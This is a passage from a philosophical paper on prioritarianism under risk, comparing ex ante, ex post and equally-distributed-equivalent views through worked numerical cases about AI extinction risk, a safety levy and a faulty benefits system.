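Ann's lone gamble must be better than the sure option, because she expects slightly more from it and Bob is unaffected. The sure option must be better than the shared gamble, because both Ann and Bob expect slightly more from it. So Ann's lone gamble must be better than the shared gamble. But whichever way the coin lands, the shared gamble gives nearly the same total as Ann's lone gamble and distributes it equally, so a prioritarian thinks the shared gamble's outcome is better. The prioritarian therefore has to give up either the new requirement or the principle that an option with a better outcome in every case is better.

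The dead certainly face no risk, but counting them changes EEDE's exchange rate in the reference case. It seems absurd that the well-being of Parfit's ancient Egyptians should affect how much we spend on AI safety. Suppose there are ten dead people for each living one. If we include them in the population, the extinction of everyone alive affects only one person in eleven, and it creates an inequality between its victims and most of the people who have ever lived. This removes most of the discount for dying together. With the square root, the exchange rate falls from 0.48 to 0.42, almost the ex post figure, whether the dead were at 30 or at 70. With −1/x, it falls from 2.33 to 1.21 if they were at 30 and to 1.27 if they were at 70.

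Fleurbaey and Zuber ask when a ranking can ignore how well the dead lived, even if it still depends on how many there are. Given their other conditions, the rule must either be utilitarian or multiply people's well-being levels instead of adding them. If well-being can take any positive value, the logarithm gives the strongest priority to the worse off that these conditions allow. Its equally distributed equivalent is the geometric mean, so each dead person multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. With ten dead people for each living one, the logarithm's exchange rate is 0.60, compared with 0.81 without them, and it stays at 0.60 however well or badly the dead lived. A function that gives at least as much priority as −1/x would qualify only if the best possible life were less than twice as good as the worst, and the reference case doesn't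 meet this condition because its levels run from 20 to 70.

To make the number of deaths irrelevant too, one must respect shared risks only for groups of a single size. If that size is one person, which would let Robinson climb his tree, one possible rule is to multiply everyone's levels together and take the expectation of the product. A disadvantaged person's fall from 30 to 20 cuts the product by a third. Extinction would reduce it almost to zero, so preventing that one fall would be worth about as much as removing a one-in-three chance of extinction, which no prioritarian should want.

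We could leave out the dead, but everyone alive will eventually die, so the population, and possibly the ranking, would change with the date of the assessment. Fleurbaey doubts that this would cause much trouble in practice. He also suggests that comparing ourselves with our ancestors is less strange than it sounds, since many people think that no generation should risk ending up worse off than earlier ones. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) reach a related result in *Fair management of social risk*, where their rule can justify spending more than a utilitarian would on preventing a climate catastrophe if it would leave people worse off than the current generation, and less if it would not. Concern for people who end up badly off is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the number of people who died long ago should affect how bad it is for eight billion people to die now.

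### Equality as a guide to extinction

Avoiding grief is a sound reason to prefer a shared fate. Schelling also observed in 1968 that if a family must fly and one of four aircraft is defective, but no one knows which, the family should travel together. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, but traveling together almost eliminates the chance that some will have to mourn the others. Any version of prioritarianism can account for this by including grief in the survivors' well-being. If each scattered death lowered five relatives' well-being from 70 to 69, the loss per death would rise from 41 to 46 units under EEDE with the square root, and from 35 to 40 under utilitarianism.

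EEDE's discount, by contrast, remains even when nobody grieves. Suppose a disaster kills half the world and could spread to the other half. With −1/x, each death in the first half counts as a loss of 46.7 units on average, and each death in the second half as a loss of 23.3, although every victim's wellbeing falls from 70 to 35. The later deaths count for half as much only because so many others are already dead, and they remove the remaining inequality between victims and survivors. Every death still makes the outcome worse under EEDE. But anyone drawn to prioritarianism by Parfit's comparison with breathing at high altitude should be uneasy about a death that matters less when others have died too.

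A prioritarian who thinks shared extinction is worse than scattered deaths can choose a different g. For example, she could average the square roots of everyone's levels in each outcome, take the logarithm of that average, and then take the expectation. A shared death would then count about 1.18 times as much as a scattered one, and the exchange rate would fall to 0.35. But this rule is even more averse to risks that everyone shares equally. Under it, an even chance of everyone being at 100 or everyone being at 4 is only as good as everyone being at 20 for certain. The equivalent certain level is 36 under ex post priority with the square root and 52 under EEDE.

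The discount also follows from premises that have little to do with extinction, so it can't be dismissed as a mere taste for equality. A scattered death counts as a loss of 41 units because a prioritarian gives extra weight to people who end up worse off than others. A shared death counts as a loss of 35 because people who will be equals whatever happens have reason to want the option with the highest expected well-being. Anyone who gives both deaths the same weight, while keeping priority for the worse off and expected-utility reasoning, has to refuse some gambles that people who will be equals whatever happens would all want to take. Ex post prioritarians do refuse them.

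## Can ex post priority make everyone's prospects worse?

It can, as a safety levy illustrates. Suppose eight billion people with a lifetime well-being of 70 face a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction, which would reduce their lifetime well-being to 35. A government can remove the whole risk by taxing everyone to pay for safeguards, but the tax would certainly lower each person's lifetime well-being by 0.38 units. (These numbers are illustrative too, and the risk is far larger than in the reference case so that the differences are easy to see.) Without the levy, each person's expected well-being is 69.65, because the risk lowers it by 0.35 units. With the levy, it is 69.62. Everyone's expected well-being is higher without the levy, so imposing it violates ex ante Pareto, and an ex ante prioritarian rejects it.

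An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root accepts the levy. Per person, the levy scores √69.62, or 8.3439, while keeping the risk scores 0.99 × √70 + 0.01 × √35, or 8.3421. She would accept any levy up to 0.41 units. With the logarithm the limit is 0.48, and with −1/x it is 0.69, nearly twice the expected loss from the risk. A levy of 0.38 units each leaves the population's total expected well-being 240 million units lower than keeping the risk would.

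A prudent household may pay more for fire insurance than its average loss because money matters more to it after a fire than before. That reason doesn't support the levy, because levels of well-being already take this difference into account. If what is best for a person is whatever gives her the highest expected well-being, as Bernoulli's hypothesis implies, the levy is insurance that nobody has reason to buy for herself.

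In many conflicts with ex ante Pareto, a defender of ex post priority can point out that someone is sure to end up badly off. Carlie and Dave's gamble, for example, left one of them at 20 however the coin landed. The levy doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up badly off, and everyone pays the same, faces the same danger and ends up equally well off whatever happens. The extra weight on level 35 is therefore purely risk aversion on other people's behalf. The highest acceptable levy exceeds the expected cost by 17%, 38% and 98% with the three functions. An expected death from extinction weighs more ex post than ex ante by almost the same percentages, so an argument against overpaying for safety is also an argument against the larger ex post weight.

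### Ord's two people

Ord (2015) found a case in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* in which ex post priority also increases inequality. The choice is between a coin toss whose outcome two people share and a sure option that leaves them at different levels of wellbeing.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble, each person | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Sure option, first person | 36 | 36 | 36 |
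| Sure option, second person | 49 | 49 | 49 |

With the square root, the sure option scores 13 ex post and the gamble scores 12. An ex post prioritarian therefore picks the sure option, even though it is more unequal, has a lower expected total (85 against 104) and is worse in expectation for both people. The other two functions give the same ranking. One can build such a case for any concave f by choosing two slightly different sure levels just below the gamble's average.

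Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, reply that prioritarians attach no intrinsic importance to inequality, so it is unclear why Ord's case should trouble them more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. That seems right, since the safety levy involves no inequality and is just as hard to accept. But Ord observes that many people preferred more equal distributions before they became prioritarians, and adopted the view because it explained this preference without supporting levelling down. Those people have a further reason to be troubled by his case. Still, the sure option spares both people an even chance of ending up at 4, and someone choosing for strangers might well want that.

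Prioritarians can avoid Ord's result without giving up expected-utility reasoning. For each outcome, EEDE finds the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then takes the expected value of those levels. It prefers the gamble, which scores 52, to the sure option, which scores 42.25. EEDE favors the option that guarantees equality in every case of this kind. That option's score equals what each person can expect from it, while the option that guarantees inequality scores below its own average expected level, which is already lower than what each person can expect under equality.

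EEDE avoids this result but violates anteriority, the principle that only each person's own chances matter. A prioritarian who keeps both anteriority and expected-utility reasoning must make a choice like the one in Ord's case. By anteriority, the shared gamble is as good as a coin toss that leaves one person at 4 and the other at 100. That toss is as good as having one person at 4 and one at 100 for certain, because it doesn't matter who occupies which level. By Pigou–Dalton, two people at 52 are better than such a pair. Tiny changes never flip a strict ranking, so two people at slightly lower and slightly different levels, such as 51.9 and 51.8, are also better than the pair, and therefore better than the shared gamble. Yet the gamble gives each of them a higher expected level.

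### One patient and many

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, had already raised a related objection, that prioritarians miss a moral difference between choosing for one person under risk and choosing between people. In their main case, a young adult will soon develop one of two impairments, each equally likely. The very severe one would keep her in bed, except for part of the day when she could use a wheelchair with other people's help. The slight one would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres. She must take one of two treatments before anyone knows which impairment she will get. One would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up all day but would still need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment. She is indifferent between the treatments, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve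 think that a stranger who chooses for her without considering how well off other people are may reasonably be indifferent too.

In the group version of the case, half the patients will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. The stranger must choose one treatment for all of them, and everyone has the same preferences as the young adult. Otsuka and Voorhoeve hold that the stranger should choose the treatment for the very severe impairment. They cite surveys in which people valued the two treatments about equally for themselves but favoured the worse-off patients when allocating treatment to a group.

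Suppose the very severe impairment leaves a person at 20, the severe one at 35, the slight one at 65 and full health at 80. Each treatment then offers 15 units. Under the square-root function, the rise from 20 to 35 is worth 1.44 and the rise from 65 to 80 is worth 0.88, whether they occur in different possible futures of one patient or in different patients. An ex post prioritarian therefore has to treat the very severe impairment in both forms of the case. She would do so for the single patient even if curing the slight impairment gave that patient 25 units instead of 15.

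Algander and Reisner (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, point out that this objection does not apply to ex ante priority, because the single patient's expected level is 50 with either treatment. But ex ante priority favours the worse-off half of the group only if the stranger knows who will develop which impairment. Otherwise every patient has the same prospects as the single one, and an ex ante prioritarian is again indifferent. EEDE gives both verdicts that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want if, like them, one leaves everyone else out of the calculation. It ranks the two treatments equally for the single patient, and for the group it scores treating the very severe impairment at 48.8 and curing the slight one at 45.

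Otsuka and Voorhoeve put more weight on another argument. In it, they allow that a stranger might give some priority to bad outcomes even when only one person is involved. Suppose a woman at 49 has an even chance of rising to 65 or falling to 36, unless someone intervenes to keep her at 49. With the square root, the gamble scores 7.03 and the certain level 7, so an ex post prioritarian narrowly favours not intervening. Now suppose there are two people at 49, with an even chance that the first will rise to 65 while the second falls to 36, and otherwise no change. The gamble still scores 0.03 more than intervening, so the ex post prioritarian again doesn't intervene. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think she should, because the person who might lose has no chance of a gain to set against that risk, and would end up worse off than the winner. They call this a shift in the moral weight of gains and losses,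 and attribute it to the separateness of persons, the fact that a benefit to one person does not compensate another.

### Intuitions, justice and autonomy

In the first published reply, *In Defence of the Priority View*, Crisp (2011) set inequality aside when comparing the two kinds of case because the description of the single-patient case does not include it. In *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011) answered that he had missed their central claim. Setting inequality aside isolates the difference between one life and two, but it also discards part of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's explanation, since one of their reasons for the shift was that the loser would end up worse off than the winner.

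Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, doubts the intuition about the single patient. He finds it natural for a stranger to protect her from the very severe impairment because it is so bad, even though she is indifferent herself. Algander and Reisner add that the surveys about a single patient concern what people want for themselves, which doesn't settle what a stranger ought to do. In their view, anyone who assumes that a stranger may always maximise one person's expected well-being has already assumed that ex post priority is false. These replies are enough to keep the case from refuting ex post priority, but they do little to explain why a stranger should override what is best for the only person the choice affects.

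Porter argues that priority for the worse off is a response to the separateness of persons, because it prevents large gains to the well off from easily justifying losses to the badly off. If prioritarians overlook anything, he thinks, it is the unity of a single life, in which a possible gain can make up for a possible loss. He gives the example of Emma, who deserves ten years in prison for a killing. A judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. This gamble would be good for Emma, since her expected sentence would be only seven and a half years, but that would not persuade anyone who believes in deserved punishment. Porter concludes that prioritarians may likewise disregard what is good for the patient in expectation, if the point of distributive justice is to protect people from bad outcomes.

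The comparison with punishment is not very convincing. On most theories, punishment does not aim at the good of the person punished, whereas prioritarians claim to care about people's good. If a gamble is good for the only person involved, it is hard to see for whose sake they would refuse it. Porter mentions Hegel's view that punishment honours the criminal, but few prioritarians will want their theory to depend on that. He also accepts that, on his account, a stranger who maximised the patient's expected well-being would commit an injustice.

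O'Neill (2012), in *Priority, Preference and Value*, gives prioritarians two ways to answer. They can distinguish what is good for the patient from what makes the outcome impersonally better, and insist on treating the very severe impairment. Or they can treat priority as a view about the value of outcomes, which leaves open what a stranger should do all things considered. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, develop the more conciliatory answer. A prioritarian can value autonomy as well as priority, and so has a reason to choose for one person as that person would choose for herself. When two people's interests conflict, no choice can follow both their wishes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block this reply by assuming that the stranger knows nothing of the person's preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that the stranger could then judge the person's well-being only by a list of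 things that are good for everyone, and many prioritarians reject such lists.

This is the easiest position for a prioritarian to hold, but it doesn't justify the levy. If each of the eight billion people would rather keep the risk than give up 0.38 units, autonomy is a reason not to impose the levy. Its higher ex post score might still make it better in one respect, but that wouldn't mean the government should impose it.

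### Parfit's defence

Parfit (2012) takes up risk in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, in reply to Otsuka and Voorhoeve. He imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can raise the person at 10 to 20, or the person at 80 to 91. Helping the better-off person gives both men an expected level of 50.5 instead of 50, yet Parfit thinks we should help the person at 10. As in the full-information argument, we would help that person if we knew who it was, and he considers it irrelevant that we don't. Next he supposes that the men's fates are tied, so that both are at 10 or both are at 80. Then he removes Ted. Tom's chances under each option are the same in all three cases. Parfit therefore finds it hard to see how we could be right to favour the option that helps Tom if he is at 10 when Ted is in the opposite position,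 but wrong to favour it when Tom is alone.

The argument is weakest where it ties the two men's fates together. While Tom and Ted are in opposite positions, we know that somebody is at 10 and that we would fail him by helping the other. Once their fates are tied, perhaps nobody is at 10. Tom's own chances haven't changed, but this means the options must rank as before only if one accepts anteriority. If Tom and Ted are the whole population, EEDE with the square root favours helping the person at 10 when the men are in opposite positions, by 45 to 40.3. When they share a fate, it favours the larger benefit, by 50.5 to 50. Parfit argues that egalitarians would still favour the smaller benefit for Tom and Ted, because most other people are at 50 and it would reduce the gap between them. That reason doesn't apply when a risk threatens everyone equally.

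Parfit also discusses such a world, in which everyone will either suffer greatly or be happy, with equal chances, and we can either relieve some of the suffering or increase the happiness by slightly more. He believes that we have more reason to relieve the suffering, even though no inequality is at stake. Many will agree, but Voorhoeve objected that relieving suffering may matter more than adding happiness no matter how well someone's life is going. In reply, Parfit describes a climber who is in great pain on a summit, but whose achievement and view make her better off than someone who isn't suffering, and he doubts that her pain must come first. Even if he is right about the climber, his example gives little support to the levy, since extinction might be quick and painless, and in the reference case it is bad because people lose years of good life.

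Parfit argues more convincingly that we should be more cautious with other people's lives than they need to be with their own. Suppose a doctor must treat an unconscious man and can't learn what he would want. Parfit thinks it plausible that the doctor should guard against the result that would leave the man worst off, and so do many people who have never heard of prioritarianism. But he adds that if the man is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, the doctor should respect his choice. Neither case exactly fits a government considering the levy. It can't ask eight billion people what they prefer, but it can find out a good deal about how they weigh risks, and its members face the same risk themselves.

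Parfit accepts that a gamble divided between two people can be harder to justify than the same gamble faced by one person. He explains this by giving priority to people with poor prospects as well as to people who end up badly off. When two people at 49 divide the gamble described earlier, the one who might lose has an expected level of only 42.5, which weakens the reason to allow it. In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka concedes that this hybrid view accounts for a shift between the one-person and two-person cases.

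However, the hybrid view cannot produce the reversal that Otsuka and Voorhoeve wanted if it applies the same f to prospects and outcomes and adds the two scores. The ex ante score of a gamble is never lower than its ex post score, and the two scores are equal for a certain option. So whenever a gamble has a higher ex post score than a certain option, it also has a higher ex ante score, and no weighting of the two can rank the certain option first. To produce the reversal, the view would need a more curved function for prospects than for outcomes. It also violates ex ante Pareto. With the square root as f and equal weight on both scores, it would accept a levy of almost 0.38 units to avoid a risk that lowers everyone's expected wellbeing by 0.35 units.

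Otsuka goes further than his joint paper and argues that someone choosing for one person may maximise that person's expected well-being. His example is an aunt deciding for her only nephew. He uses an aunt rather than a parent because a parent would have a special duty to promote the child's interests. Otsuka measures the size of a benefit by the gambles that an ideally rational, self-interested person would take to get it. If the nephew would be indifferent between a certain well-being of 35 and an even chance of 70 or zero, those numbers already include any caution he has about bad outcomes. Applying f to them counts that caution twice, and can lead his aunt to choose what he would rationally reject.

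A prioritarian can avoid this by rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis and measuring well-being in some other way. If everyone were as cautious about their own well-being as the square root implies, they would all want the levy at 0.38 units, but for their own good rather than because the worse off have priority.

### Which kind of case is extinction?

In the levy case, the extinction risk resembles the single patient's gamble, except that eight billion people face it and all win or lose together. Nobody gains from anyone else's loss, and a government that declined the levy could truthfully tell each person that it had improved her prospects. Adding people in this way shouldn't change anyone's view of the gamble. Porter notes that Otsuka and Voorhoeve themselves allow for many-person versions of their one-person cases, in which their intuitions stay the same.

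The reference case also contains a conflict between people, because removing the risk lowers disadvantaged people from 30 to 20. In *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), Otsuka distinguishes the complaint that prioritarians ignore justifications that appeal to a person's own prospects from the complaint that they ignore the competing claims of different people. The complaint about prospects applies to how much the risk should count for each person exposed to it, since that depends on weighing her own possible futures. How her claim compares with that of someone at 30 is a question about competing claims, which a prioritarian can answer by giving more weight to the person who is worse off.

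If the complaint about prospects is sound, we should first count the risk for each exposed person as her expected loss, which is 0.000035 units in the reference case, and only then give priority to the disadvantaged. This gives the ex ante figures for named victims, so with the square root, 16,650 present harms equal the extinction risk, instead of 19,500. Suppose the government could remove the risk only by leaving 18,000 named people to fall from 30 to 20. An ex post prioritarian would do it. The 18,000 could object that they were sacrificed for a degree of caution that none of the eight billion had reason to give up their own well-being for. With −1/x, this caution makes up half of the weight that ex post priority gives to extinction.

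The objection is strongest in the case of infants. The newborn would reach 70 if she lived and be left at 1 if she died, so a 1% chance of death lowers her expected lifetime well-being by 0.69 units. To remove that risk, an ex post prioritarian would accept a certain loss to the child of 1.2 units with the square root, 2.9 with the logarithm and 28.6 with −1/x, which would leave her at about 41. A parent who cared only about the child would not accept the last of these losses. Yet under that same weighting, one such expected death equalled 59 present harms.

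The objection applies to only part of the extra weight, because extinction would leave its victims at very different levels of wellbeing, and giving priority to the worst off among them involves comparing people. But if one person in twenty is a newborn, inequality among the victims explains less than a tenth of the gap between the ex ante and ex post weights under the function −1/x. The rest comes from aversion to a risk that everyone shares, which the levy makes hard to defend.

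## Does ex ante priority give consistent advice over time?

An ex ante prioritarian never has to defend the safety levy, because she never imposes an option when another gives everyone better prospects. But people's prospects depend on what the decision-maker knows, so they change whenever she learns something. The advice of ex ante priority can then reverse, even if she always knew she would get the new information.

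### A list of names

Suppose a faulty benefits system will lower the well-being of 10,000 of a million disadvantaged people from 30 to 20, and in January nobody knows which ones. The government can afford either to repair the system or to run a safety programme that lowers the extinction risk by 0.575 in a million, which prevents 4,600 expected deaths. The programme prevents 0.46 expected deaths for each harm the repair would prevent. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root equates a harm to an unnamed person with 0.44 expected deaths, so she chooses the programme. In March an audit names the 10,000 people. She equates a harm to a named person with 0.48 expected deaths, so she now wants to cancel the programme and repair the system.

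The ex ante prioritarian knew in January that the audit was coming in March and that she would want to switch, whichever names it contained. Adler and Sanchirico distinguish this from an ordinary response to news. A rational planner often acts differently after learning something, but she does what she had planned to do in that event. In January the ex ante prioritarian preferred to keep the programme whatever the names turned out to be, and in March she rejects that plan even though her values have not changed.

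The reversal can be wasteful. Suppose by March the repair comes too late for 300 of the victims. The other 9,700 harms still count as much as about 4,660 expected deaths, so she cancels the programme anyway. She ends up with no safety programme and 300 victims she could have protected by starting with the repair.

She might foresee this. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call a chooser sophisticated if she predicts her own later choices and treats them as constraints on what she does now. A sophisticated ex ante prioritarian would pay for the repair in January, even though she then thinks the safety programme is better. Or she might try to avoid learning the names. In January the repair is worth only about 4,370 expected deaths to her, so she would give up as much as 230 expected deaths' worth of safety to stop the audit. It is hard to accept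 a view that gives a government a reason not to find out whom it is harming.

Learning the names doesn't change the exchange rate under ex post priority or EEDE. Ex post priority has a rate of 0.41 and favours the safety programme in both months, while EEDE has a rate of 0.48 and favours the repair in both. Only ex ante priority reverses its advice, and with the square-root function this happens only if the programme prevents between 0.44 and 0.48 expected deaths per harm. The range is wider for more curved functions.

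### Alice and Bob

The switch in March at least improves the prospects of the million people exposed to the faulty system. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) constructs a case in which following ex ante priority gives everyone worse prospects than they could have had.

Suppose we toss a fair coin and then choose between an equal and an unequal outcome for Alice and Bob. The equal outcome leaves both at 49. The unequal outcome leaves Alice at 80 and Bob at 20 if the coin landed heads, and the reverse if it landed tails. (Gustafsson states the case in algebra. The numbers here are the levels from Carlie and Dave's gamble, which fit that algebra.) Before the toss, we have four possible plans.

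| Plan | Alice's expected level | Bob's expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome either way | 49 | 49 |
| Equal if heads, unequal if tails | 34.5 | 64.5 |
| Unequal if heads, equal if tails | 64.5 | 34.5 |
| Unequal outcome either way | 50 | 50 |

Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. With the square root, the equal outcome is better, as it was for Carlie and Dave, so an ex ante prioritarian chooses it whether the coin lands heads or tails. By following her view at each choice, she carries out the plan in the first row, which gave Alice and Bob an expected 49 each before the toss, compared with 50 each under the plan in the last row.

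The same thing happens with any concave f if the equal level is close enough to 50. Gustafsson concludes that ex ante priority violates a sequential version of ex ante Pareto, under which we should not follow a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone higher expected well-being.

Ex post priority and EEDE also choose the equal outcome after the toss, so they violate the sequential principle too. But their defenders had already given up ex ante Pareto, whereas respecting it was the main advantage of the ex ante version. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) say that anyone who wants to give the worst off more priority than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between "irrationality and paternalism". An ex ante prioritarian gives up expected-utility reasoning for society to avoid overriding what is best for everyone, but over a sequence of choices she may override it anyway.

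The police district discussed earlier has the same structure. Ex ante priority favoured installing facial recognition there. Suppose a trial run then reveals which resident the system will misidentify. Whoever that resident is, ex ante priority now recommends cancelling the system, which leaves everyone at 30. Many people will think the police chief would be right to cancel. Those who do should doubt that the higher expected levels were a good reason to install the system.

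Someone might object that the plan with the unequal outcomes isn't available, because we know that we will choose equality once the coin has landed. Gustafsson replies that we would choose equality only because we follow ex ante priority, which is the view in question. A person can also form an intention to do what she knows she won't do, though the intention may be irrational. And if we could bind ourselves before the toss, then under ex ante priority we should sign a contract for the unequal outcomes and, once the coin had landed, break it if we could.

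### Keeping to an earlier plan

One way to make the advice consistent is to rank whole plans from a fixed moment and then keep to the best one. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. If the moment is just before the toss, the plan with unequal outcomes scores 14.1, the plan with equal outcomes scores 14, and each mixed plan scores 13.9. A resolute ex ante prioritarian therefore chooses the unequal outcome however the coin lands. In the benefits case, if she ranks plans from January, she keeps the safety programme after the audit.

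Gustafsson objects that the choice of moment is arbitrary. The toss comes first in the example only because the description starts there, and it could start earlier. If each person instead ranks plans from the first choice she ever faces, the inconsistency can remain. Suppose Alice chooses if the coin lands heads, Bob chooses if it lands tails, and neither has made a choice before. Each would begin ranking after the toss and choose equality, so together they would still carry out the plan that was worse for both.

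Ranking everything from the beginning of time would give all choosers the same starting point. But Alice might never have been born, and it is doubtful that she has any level of well-being in a history without her. If she doesn't, her expected well-being at the beginning of time is undefined, and the formula can't be applied to her.

His other objection seems more serious. After heads, we know that keeping to the plan puts Alice at 80 and Bob at 20, when both could be at 49. We would be taking 29 units from Bob to give Alice 31 because he would have won if the coin had landed tails. Prioritarians expect some of their choices to turn out badly for the worse off, but here the chooser knowingly passes over the worse-off person. In the benefits case, a resolute government would have to tell 10,000 people it can now identify that their losses count for less because it couldn't identify them in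 January.

This objection doesn't undermine the sequential principle. Before the toss, Alice's and Bob's expectations describe what may still happen to them, so a view whose advice will lower both expectations has a problem at that point, even if those expectations no longer matter after the toss.

Adler and Sanchirico consider a defence of ex ante priority that faces a similar difficulty. It holds that a policy is just if people would agree to it, and that people who cared only about their own well-being would agree in advance to any policy that improved everyone's prospects. But they would agree to different policies as they learned more. The philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon avoid this problem by using an imagined agreement only once, to choose the principles that people then live by. A government could likewise use ex ante priority once, to fix the share of its AI budget that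 goes to preventing extinction, and keep to that share after learning who would be affected. The advice would be consistent, but the share would depend on how much the government knew at the time.

### Long shots

A tiny chance of an enormous benefit can also distort ex ante priority, even when there is only one choice to make. Suppose a disadvantaged woman has a 99% chance of a lifetime level of 30 and a 1% chance that AI will raise her to 10,000, perhaps by curing ageing. Her expected level is 129.7. If a faulty system lowers the likely outcome from 30 to 20, her expected level falls to 119.8. With the square root, this harm has a weight of 0.44 ex ante, compared with 1.01 for someone who is certain to fall from 30 to 20, even though she has a 99% chance of ending up at 20 too.

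Her small hope hardly affects how much the harm counts for a utilitarian, who treats it as a loss of 9.9 units instead of 10, or for an ex post prioritarian, who gives it 99% of its usual weight. Ex ante priority reduces the weight much more because it treats her as already very well off. The reduction is larger for functions that are supposed to give more priority to the worse off. The harm keeps 44% of its weight with the square root, about a fifth with the logarithm, and 4% with −1/x.

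The objection comes from an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests*. One commenter imagined a person who is virtually certain to grow up poor and ill, suffer years of torture and die at 25, but who has a tiny chance of an unimaginably good life. If that life is good enough, ex ante priority implies that we shouldn't spend even a cent to prevent her suffering, because the money would do more good elsewhere. The original poster agreed that this was too harsh, and thought it would still be too harsh if her chance of the wonderful life were 10%. He suspected that the problem might be using expected values at all.

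The discussion also covered whose probabilities should count. If each person's own probabilities counted, someone who expected to spend eternity in heaven would have almost no claim to help with an illness on earth. The author therefore used the decision-maker's probabilities. The commenter replied that a decision-maker who thinks frozen bodies may one day be revived would then have less reason to help elderly people who have paid to be frozen. The author found this acceptable, arguing that people with much better prospects should get somewhat less priority and that we could be wrong either way about whether they will be revived.

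This is harder to accept when the hope concerns AI, because it might apply to everyone AI harms today. An official who sees even a 1% chance that AI will bring everyone a life at 10,000 must discount the claim of each person wrongly accused by a benefits system. She must also give extinction more weight, because it would end the same hope for the eight billion people at 70. With the square root, the ex ante exchange rate for a named victim falls from 0.48 expected deaths to 0.09. The utilitarian rate falls from 0.29 to 0.07, so the victim keeps hardly any priority. The ex post rate also falls, but only from 0.41 to 0.30. If the hope later fails, ex ante priority restores the full weight of claims like the victim's, but by then the victim is already at 20.

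The effect is so large only because 10,000 is far above the level of any life in the reference case. A 10% chance of reaching 100 would lower the ex ante weight of the woman's harm from 1.01 to 0.79, and nearly half of that reduction comes from the harm being 90% likely instead of certain. Someone who thinks a life can't be much better than 100 can mostly ignore the objection, but someone who hopes AI will let people live for thousands of years probably thinks a life can be much better than that.

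### Diamond's coin

McCarthy (2008), in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*, nevertheless preferred the ex ante version. He judged ex post priority too implausible to compete seriously with utilitarianism. He found ex ante priority defensible, but added that its motivation is very different from the usual reasons for the priority view, which are about people whose lives go badly. Ex ante priority is easier to motivate as a view about how to distribute chances.

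In 1967, in reply to Harsanyi, the economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known argument for caring about chances. Suppose two equally deserving people could each gain one unit of well-being from an indivisible good. We can give it to the first person or toss a coin for it. By expected-utility reasoning, the two options are equally good if it makes no difference who benefits. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives the second person "a fair shake". If both start from zero, the toss also scores higher on the ex ante formula with the square root, at 1.41 compared with 1 for the direct gift. Ex post, both options score 1.

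Adler and Sanchirico, drawing on a reply by John Broome, doubt that this is a reason to use the ex ante formula. Suppose we have tossed the coin and the first person has won. We could now give her the good or toss again. Tossing again would equalise their prospects, so the ex ante formula ranks it higher, but nobody thinks that two tosses are fairer than one. The result is absurd if each further toss uses up some of the good. If there are 100 units at first and each further toss uses up one, a planner who uses the square root and looks only one toss ahead will keep tossing until two units are left.

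Equal expected well-being doesn't guarantee a fair procedure either. In another of Broome's examples, we could give the good to the shorter person, whom we can already identify, or to the person with less Jewish ancestry, whom we could identify only through research. Before we do the research, each person has an even chance under the ancestry rule, so the ex ante formula ranks it above the height rule. By the same reasoning, an opaque scoring model would count as a fair lottery before anyone runs it.

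These examples show that the ex ante formula is a poor measure of fairness, but they don't show that fair chances have no value. Someone who loses a fair toss still had a chance at the good, which she wouldn't have had if we had given it directly to the other person. Once the coin lands, that chance no longer affects the formula's ranking.

### Remembering the chances people had

Bradley and Stefánsson develop a view on which chances matter in themselves. They suggest that a half chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good, so giving two people a half chance each is better than giving one person the good for certain. If having had a chance still counts after a coin toss, giving the good to the winner is better than giving it to the same person without a toss, and there is no reason to toss again.

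The usual argument that such preferences lead to inconsistency assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and that a plan is exactly as good as a single act with the same final results. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a person who values chances sometimes has good reason to reject both assumptions. If she rejects them, she doesn't have to reverse her plans.

Their view does less to support the ex ante prioritarian in the benefits case, because they use "chance" to mean an objective probability, not somebody's degree of belief. If the faulty software and the claimants' records already settle whom it will accuse, the victims never had a 99% chance of escaping, and the officials just didn't know who they were. In that case, valuing chances is no reason to give the harm less weight in January than in March.

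A laboratory experiment described in *When Fairness Isn't Fair* provides some evidence that people can care about fair chances and still be consistent over time. Subjects most often chose the option that gave people fair chances at the start, then switched to the one with fairer results later. How they planned ahead, and whether they wanted to commit themselves in advance, strongly supported the explanation that they were consistently applying rules of fairness that don't depend only on consequences, even though the switch looks like the inconsistency of ex ante priority. This makes the switch less puzzling as behaviour, but it doesn't show that the rules are good ones.

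The economists Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber also try to give fair chances some weight within an ex post approach. In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (2022), a presentation of work in progress, they propose two families of rules that start from the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome. One family multiplies this level by a factor that equals 1 when everyone had the same expectation and falls as expectations become more unequal. The other gives more weight, within each outcome, to people whose expectations were worse. They state the rules for resources such as income, but the same formulas can apply to well-being.

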